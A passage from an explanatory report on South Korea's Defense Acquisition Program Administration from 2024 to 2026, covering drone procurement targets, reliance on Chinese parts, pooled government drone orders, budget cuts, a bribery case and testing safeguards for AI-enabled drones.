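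The largest promise on drones in Seok's first months came from a presidential body, the Defense Innovation Committee, which announced on 2 May 2024 that the forces would more than double their drones by 2026. They would buy South Korean commercial drones through rapid acquisition and speed up the delivery of those still in development. Jang Ho-jin, the national security adviser, chaired the meeting, and the head of DAPA attended along with the service chiefs and officials from other ministries, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Jang Hojin, Director of National Security Office, "Double the Number of Drones by 2026"*.

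The committee did not publish a starting figure. If the total was still near 710, as it was in late 2022, doubling it meant roughly 1,400 drones, most of which could have been small and cheap. It is uncertain whether the forces met the target by 2026. In June of that year, a new defence minister announced a much larger plan for 20,000 drones.

At the same meeting, the committee also decided to seek an increase in spending on improvements to existing weapons, from about 1 percent of the weapons budget to about 5 percent. This could have given Seok more room to act, because modest improvements are among the few things the agency's head can start without a new requirement.

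### Sixty technologies and the problem of Chinese parts

On 20 June 2024 DAPA and the industry ministry agreed to develop 60 technologies for materials and components in five fields: space, AI, manned-unmanned teaming, robotics and semiconductors. They had collected 107 proposals from companies, universities, research institutes and the military. About 30 experts narrowed down the proposals based on dependence on foreign suppliers, security of supply and benefit to the wider economy. The ministry kept the full list secret for security reasons, but The Asia Business Daily's *Space, AI, Robots... Government Focuses Support on 60 Technologies* gives examples, including radio modules for drones, materials for aircraft engines and hybrid power systems for tanks.

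The agreement behind the list dates from June 2023, when Eom was head. DAPA had already named almost the same five fields in September 2021, under Kang Eun-ho, with unmanned vehicles in place of teaming. Three heads in a row, under two presidents, therefore worked with nearly the same priorities. Under Seok, DAPA added a roadmap for the parts inside the machines.

Seok met drone companies, the Drone Operations Command and ADD in Pocheon on 10 September 2024. The companies said they depended heavily on China for engines and batteries, and that Chinese export controls could cut off their supply. They asked for tax relief, loans and better facilities to give them time to develop their own parts. The Asia Business Daily reported that Seok cited China's restrictions on antimony, a metal with military uses, and said he expected more controls of this kind. He said South Korea had to become technologically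 self-reliant and promised policy support.

Chinese parts create both a security problem and a supply problem, and banning them does not easily solve either. South Korean officials can inspect a domestic manufacturer and trace its suppliers, but they have almost no way to find out which parts of an imported drone are Chinese, according to BizHanKook. Buying from an ally therefore does not guarantee a drone without Chinese parts. Local parts are also hard to make cheaply if DAPA orders only a handful of each model, because a motor manufacturer cannot spread the cost of a factory over many units.

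In April 2025 DAPA and the industry ministry announced a joint civil-military programme of 132 projects, including a very small attack drone. The programme was worth 113.4 billion won and shared among 15 ministries. About 72 billion won was for materials, parts and equipment in fields such as AI, semiconductors, robotics and drones, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Implementation Plan for Civil-Military Technology Cooperation Project Finalized*.

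The dependence on Chinese parts outlasted Seok's term. In June 2026 Defence Minister Ahn Gyu-back promised to use only South Korean components in the forces' new drones (The Star, *Seoul to boost drone power*, 2026). Two months later Hwang In-seong, who coordinates technology for a government unmanned-systems project, said the domestic market for parts such as motors was still small (Financial News, *K-drone ecosystem needs to be revitalized...technology-focused support is urgently needed*, 2026).

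### Counter-drone companies and the missing test range

Seok met makers of counter-drone equipment on 3 April 2025, more than two years after the incursion. One small company was close to an export deal in Southeast Asia but had nowhere in South Korea to show customers its longer-range jammer. Such demonstrations need a large area of empty airspace, and the law on radio waves restricts jamming. A company developing weapons that physically destroy drones also had nowhere to demonstrate them to Middle Eastern buyers.

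DAPA officials said they were considering military firing ranges and new sites on the west coast. They were also working with the army and the Joint Chiefs on ways to protect tanks and howitzers from attack drones, after heavy losses of armour in Ukraine.

BizHanKook's *Two Conditions for Securing Competitiveness in Next-Generation Export Item 'Anti-Drone'* welcomed these promises but argued that DAPA was less prepared for counter-drone projects than for drones. Of the three main projects, only the one for front-line areas was close to a procurement plan. The article also described a deadlock that the trial purchases were meant to break. The military did not trust South Korean equipment enough to buy it, but small companies needed sales to pay for improvements because most of DAPA's research money went to large firms. The article proposed that the government fund production and improvement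 together when a product falls short of the requirement. Seok could not make the forces buy from small firms, though he could direct research money to them.

### From Yoon to Lee Jae-myung

Lee Jae-myung became president in June 2025 and kept Seok for just over five months. In July Lee questioned whether a general should run the defence ministry's office for advanced strategic planning, and the cabinet changed the decree so that only a senior civilian could, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Director of Advanced Strategic Planning at Defense Ministry to Shift from General*. At the Armed Forces Day ceremony that autumn, Lee promised a smaller, smarter military with AI combat robots and autonomous drones, partly because South Korea has a shrinking number of young people to conscript.

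The change of president also affected funding. Yoon had ordered faster work on stealth drones in January 2023, but one of the main projects, a multipurpose stealth drone for reconnaissance and strikes, reportedly stopped when his government cut research spending and restarted after Lee took office. The ministry showed only a mock-up of it at the ceremony. In this case the president's budget mattered more than his orders or anything the head of DAPA had announced. Lee's government proposed to raise the defence budget for 2026 by 8.2 percent, to 66.3 trillion won.

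At his last parliamentary audit, on 17 October 2025, Seok said DAPA would concentrate on developing and modernising crewed and uncrewed weapons and on expanding exports, with the United States, Canada and Saudi Arabia among its partners. He had promised much the same under Yoon in February 2024. The main addition was cooperation with the United States in naval shipbuilding, which he hoped would bring South Korean companies into the global supply chain.

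Seok probably kept the same priorities under both presidents because they wanted roughly the same things from DAPA, though he may instead have had firm priorities of his own. Yoon wanted AI and drones to answer North Korea and to sell abroad. Lee wanted them for the same reasons, and also to make up for the shortage of soldiers.

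## Lee Yong-cheol: pooled drone orders, faster purchase and AI, 2025 to 2026

Lee Yong-cheol returned to DAPA as its head in November 2025, about nineteen years after he left. He is a lawyer who advised Roh Moo-hyun's 2002 presidential campaign and then worked in Roh's office on civil and legal affairs. In 2005 he led the government task force that prepared for DAPA's creation, but he resigned as the agency's first deputy head after about ten months. Hwang (2026), in *DAPA chief tapped as justice minister*, reported that he also had ties to President Lee Jae-myung. From 2011 he ran a city-funded agency that supported local businesses in Seongnam, where the future president was mayor.

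At a seminar for DAPA's twentieth anniversary on 19 June 2026, Lee said that AI, drones and manned-unmanned teaming were changing the battlefield too fast for existing purchasing procedures (최, 2026, *이용철 "방사청 개청 20년...방산 수출 70배로 성장*). But he spoke mainly about exports, arguing that they now drove the whole defence industry. Yearly export orders had grown from $250 million when the agency opened to $15.4 billion in 2025.

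### Pooling the government's drone orders

Four days later DAPA held a forum on *integrated drone acquisition*, its plan to pool the drone purchases of separate public bodies into large orders of few models. Until then each ministry had bought its own drones, so manufacturers received small orders for many different models. The plan also covers equipment for stopping drones. Jeong Gi-yeong, who runs DAPA's future-forces programmes, said the main aim was to give South Korean manufacturers a larger and steadier market, and that a single purchasing procedure was only part of it.

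Larger orders should lower the price because a manufacturer can spread its fixed costs over more drones. Suppose tooling and certification for one model cost 1 billion won, and parts and labour cost 5 million won per drone. If ten public bodies each order 200 drones of a different model, each drone costs 10 million won. If they together order 2,000 drones of the same model, each costs 5.5 million won. The same arithmetic applies to the motors and other parts that South Korean companies now import from China.

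Larger weapons offer some evidence for this. At the anniversary seminar, researchers from Myongji University presented a study of about 2,000 South Korean defence companies, which found that a rise in exports put more factory capacity to use immediately and lowered production costs after about three years, according to the Miami Herald's *South Korea seeks to turn defense exports into growth engine*. An executive at Hyundai Rotem said that Poland's large order for K2 tanks had made the tank cheaper for South Korea's own army too. But pooled drone orders would have to bring savings sooner, because a small drone may be out of date in three years, while a tank design can stay in production for decades. A flaw in the one chosen drone model would also affect every buyer.

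The hardest part is getting the buyers to ask for the same thing. Cho Jun-hyun, who leads DAPA's task force on the plan, told the forum that pooling would be almost impossible if each buyer insisted on exact specifications. DAPA wants buyers to describe the mission instead, such as patrolling five square kilometres for an hour. They could also give a range, such as a flight time of 20 to 40 minutes. One model could then satisfy several buyers, and manufacturers could improve it without breaking the terms of the order.

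Under the plan 최 describes, each ministry sends its needs to the Office for Government Policy Coordination, which works for the prime minister. DAPA reviews the technology and selects the needs that it can combine. A new national committee on drone policy then makes the final decision. DAPA leaves out drones that need high security or do one specialised job, including loitering munitions. The plan would therefore do little directly for loitering munitions, the kind of drone that has attracted most attention in Ukraine.

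DAPA aimed to settle the plan's direction and sign memoranda of understanding with the buyers by September 2026, start pooling orders in 2027 and begin a longer-term phase in 2028. Such memoranda do not usually oblige anyone to place an order. The national committee did not yet exist in June, and the government needed to amend the Drone Act to create it.

The idea came partly from a task force under the prime minister's office. On 4 June it had published a national strategy on drones and counter-drone defence, with pooled purchasing as one of its ten or so main tasks. The same day, at a council led by the defence and industry ministers, the defence ministry presented plans for common standards for drones with both military and civilian uses, and for an AI model designed for defence work. DAPA was the natural agency to pool the orders because it already ran the government's largest and most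 complicated purchases, but it needed the prime minister's office to bring in the other ministries.

### The August report and the bill

Lee presented DAPA's plans for the second half of 2026 to the president on 5 August. The most prominent was a nuclear-powered submarine, for which the agency promised a project plan by the end of the year. On AI, DAPA proposed developing chips, as well as drones and robots that use "physical AI", meaning AI that controls a machine's movements. Kim also reported plans for a fund to support exports, help for defence start-ups, and joint purchasing of naval and coast guard vessels, which applies pooled ordering to ships.

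The work on chips already had support in the National Assembly, whose defence committee had approved a Defense Semiconductor Support Act in April. The bill was one of 19 listed in 국방부's *Will Spare No Effort to Ensure Smooth Implementation of Legislation* (2026). The committee's approval shows that DAPA was not the first to raise the subject, though it did not make the bill law.

DAPA also told the president that it would expand rapid trials of AI and unmanned systems, partly reversing its 2024 decision to drop trial purchases. The earlier trials had led to few follow-on orders because troops tried the products before the Joint Chiefs had decided that the forces needed them. More trials would have the same result unless the law also changed, so the bill in Lee's report probably mattered more than the trials.

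The government has provisionally named the law the Advanced Defense Capabilities Projects Act. Won Jong-dae, an assistant defence minister, said in June that it would shorten the process from planning a requirement to delivering the weapon, which officials said could take about 15 years. DAPA's Cho said that in rapid development, troops would use an early version and report on it, developers would change it, and troops would test it again. For finished drones in the pooled orders, the buyer's inspection on delivery would replace the formal tests.

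Lawmakers from the governing and opposition parties promised at the anniversary seminar to support faster purchasing, but in early November the defence ministry was still seeking a separate law for it. The July reform that merged the early studies of a requirement had taken effect by then, but it only shortened the existing sequence. The new law would let the forces start with an incomplete product and settle many of the details later, which the head of DAPA cannot permit on his own.

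### The ministry's 20,000 drones and its new headquarters

The largest drone programme of Lee's time at DAPA belonged to the defence ministry. On 26 June 2026 Defence Minister Ahn Gyu-back announced that the forces would buy more than 20,000 cheap, expendable drones, including short-range reconnaissance drones and loitering munitions. The ministry also wanted to speed up K-LUCAS, a South Korean version of an American long-range attack drone, by simplifying its requirements for developers. Bahk (2026), in *Korea launches joint drone headquarters*, quoted Ahn as saying that large numbers of cheap drones were changing how countries fight wars, a reference to Ukraine and the Middle East.

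The ministry wants every member of the forces to be able to fly a drone, a goal it promotes with the slogan "500,000 drone warriors." It planned to supply about 11,000 training drones in 2026 and around 60,000 by 2029, or roughly one for each squad.

Ahn also broke up the Drone Operations Command, which President Yoon had ordered set up after the North Korean incursion of December 2022. Its successor, the Defense Drone Headquarters, began work on 1 November 2026 and held its opening ceremony the next day. It has 100 staff, compared with about 280 at the old command, but more than half are majors or above, up from 17 percent. The headquarters does not command combat units. The ministry is moving the old command's units and drones to the army, air force and marines, and each service will carry out its own reconnaissance and strikes.

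According to *Korea swaps drone command for smaller agency focused on development, procurement* (Bahk, 2026), the services, the Joint Chiefs and DAPA keep their existing roles in the purchasing process. The new headquarters looks for overlap among the services' proposed requirements, tries to standardise the equipment, and supports testing and certification.

Critics fear that this adds another review. In a column on the day of the ceremony, 오 warned that South Korea would lose a drone war once the headquarters became "a roof on a roof", a Korean expression for a redundant layer of authority. He pointed out that the ministry had budgeted for little more than a new sign and some office changes. Some duplication seems likely, because DAPA's task force wants to reduce the number of models across the government and the headquarters wants to do so across the forces. Both may therefore review an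 ordinary reconnaissance drone for the army.

Ministry officials had already said in June that the mission was changing, not shrinking. They argued that Ukraine had also begun with specialised drone units and then moved drones into its divisions, brigades and battalions, and that different services need different drones. In November an official added that drone strikes work better when the forces combine them with artillery and aircraft. The ministry also wants a purchasing system like the American Blue UAS programme, in which the government certifies commercial drones in advance. The headquarters would help to test a drone once, and DAPA could then buy it for several services without starting again. If that works, the extra body could save time, but the system was still a proposal when the headquarters opened.

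Shin Jong-woo of the Korea Defense and Security Forum agreed that drones belong with the services, but objected that the armed forces did not understand modern drone warfare or how to buy drones. He said they took far too long and kept adding expensive systems. Neither a new headquarters nor a faster contract from DAPA would change those habits.

### The budget for Arion-SMET

DAPA can choose a product and still not get the budget it requests. In July 2026 it chose Hanwha Aerospace's Arion-SMET, an unmanned ground vehicle, after close competition between Hanwha and Hyundai Rotem. The first phase of the programme is worth 49.6 billion won, and the army plans a second phase worth ten times as much. DAPA asked for 8.8 billion won for 2027, but the government's budget proposal included only 350 million, about 4 percent of the request (Financial News reported 3 percent).

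The newspaper obtained the figures from Yoo Yong-won, an opposition member of the Assembly's defence committee. They differ sharply between equipment from South Korean companies and a loitering munition the forces plan to buy abroad.

| Programme | DAPA's request (billion won) | 2027 proposal (billion won) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multipurpose unmanned vehicle (Arion-SMET) | 8.8 | 0.35 | 4% |
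| Coastal surveillance drone | 43.4 | 0.24 | 0.6% |
| Rifle-firing drone | 10.3 | 4.3 | 42% |
| Medium-range loitering munition from abroad | 40.3 | 38.4 | 95% |

The first three programmes together received about 8 percent of what DAPA had requested. Yoo called the government's response to unmanned warfare slow, and critics accused the military of neglecting South Korean industry while talking about future war.

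There was good reason to hold back money for the two drones. Financial News' *Domestic Unmanned Systems Draw Strong Interest Despite Being Undervalued* (2026) reported that both rifle-firing models offered in 2026 had failed to meet the performance requirements. DAPA had also stopped evaluating a coastal surveillance drone that fell short, two years after a controversy over Chinese-made equipment in the same programme. DAPA had first ordered both kinds of drone for trials in 2020, under Wang Jung-hong, but after six years and five heads there was still no model that the forces could buy in quantity.

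None of this explains the cut to Arion-SMET, which had passed its evaluation and performed successfully in a demonstration in Romania in May. The cut may have been a matter of timing, since DAPA chose the vehicle only weeks before the government finished its budget proposal, and officials may have expected to pay for little in the first year. The programme continues under its contract with DAPA, and Hanwha said it would prepare for mass production as planned. The budget proposal then went to the National Assembly, which could restore the money.

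### Checks on a faster process

A corruption case that summer gave the agency a reason for caution. On 28 July prosecutors in Suwon indicted a detained DAPA employee on bribery charges, accusing the employee of taking about 460 million won in money and goods from the weapons company LIG D&A between 2021 and 2023. In return, the employee allegedly leaked project information and gave the company high scores in bidding, including for a submarine data link, according to The Asia Business Daily's *DAPA to Consider Project Suspension for Employee Detained on Bribery Charges*. The employee had judged four LIG D&A bids, and the company won three.

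Lee apologised on 18 August, saying he felt responsible as head of the agency although the events had happened before his term. He described the case as one person's misconduct, because investigators had found no sign that other employees took part. Even so, DAPA changed how it selects the judges of company proposals. It used to draw them from employees who had volunteered. Now it randomly picks five times as many candidates as it needs, whether or not they are interested, and the head randomly draws the judges from that group.

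Since July DAPA has also discarded the highest and lowest scores. This removes a single corrupt score but only weakens the effect of two. If five of seven judges give a bid 80 points and two corrupt judges give it 100, discarding one 80 and one 100 lowers the average from about 86 to 84. The rule also does nothing about leaked information. Yang doubts in *DAPA Fails to End Corruption... Every Measure Falls Short* that the changes will be enough. He recalls that Jang Myeong-jin tried integrity pledges for arms brokers and a data system to detect corrupt officials and contractors after an earlier scandal in 2015.

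Punishing the company could delay weapons. DAPA said it would cancel contracts if it confirmed a criminal connection, but cancelling a project that is 70 or 80 percent complete could set the forces back by years. LIG D&A could also be banned from bidding for six months to five years if an executive broke the company's integrity pledge. Its main competitor, Hanwha Aerospace, may also face a ban, over an explosion in June that killed five workers. Yang reports in *How Far Will Sanctions Go in the LIG D&A Corruption Case* that if both companies were banned, DAPA would struggle to find other suppliers for many projects, especially guided weapons.

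The alleged payments concerned major development projects, which get the most reviews, and those reviews did not prevent them. The case therefore does not show that faster purchasing leads to bribery. But pooled orders would put more money at stake in each decision, because a company could win or lose the government's whole demand for a type of drone at once. Choosing judges at random will matter more if integrated acquisition succeeds.

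Product tests are a separate safeguard, and the failures of 2026 are a strong reason to keep them. In August, a medium-sized loitering munition still in development crashed four seconds after take-off during a test at sea. A buyer inspecting a drone on delivery might notice a defect that obvious, but could easily miss one that appears only in bad weather or under jamming.

AI makes this harder because, if developers keep updating a drone's software after troops receive it, the version in use may behave differently from the one testers approved. For an armed drone, the most important question is whether it can select and attack a target without a person's approval. A requirement that describes only the mission could leave the manufacturer to decide this. DAPA could address both problems by writing human approval into the requirement and repeating the relevant tests after each major update.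 Kim's account of Lee's August report covers AI drones and robots but mentions no such rule, although a short briefing on the year's priorities would probably not include one.

### Lee's move to the justice ministry

President Lee nominated Lee Yong-cheol as justice minister on 6 November 2026, after his first choice, Kim Seung-won, withdrew over allegations about the approval of a drug trial. At the hearing on 24 November, the opposition argued that the president wanted a minister who would help to drop the criminal charges against him, while the governing party pointed to Lee Yong-cheol's experience in Roh's office and at DAPA. The dispute had little to do with drones or procurement. Three days later, the committee adopted its report after the opposition walked out, and the president approved the appointment the same day, according to *李대통령, 법무장관 임명 재가⋯정성호 이임 3개월 만* (정, 2026).

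Lee had led DAPA for just over a year, less than the average tenure. 정 reported that Lee's first priority as justice minister would be the country's new criminal justice system, and did not name a successor at DAPA. Ahn, who had announced the 20,000 drones, had left the defence ministry in September. The first pooled drone orders, due in 2027, would therefore fall to a new head of DAPA working with a new defence minister, neither of whom had designed the drone programme.
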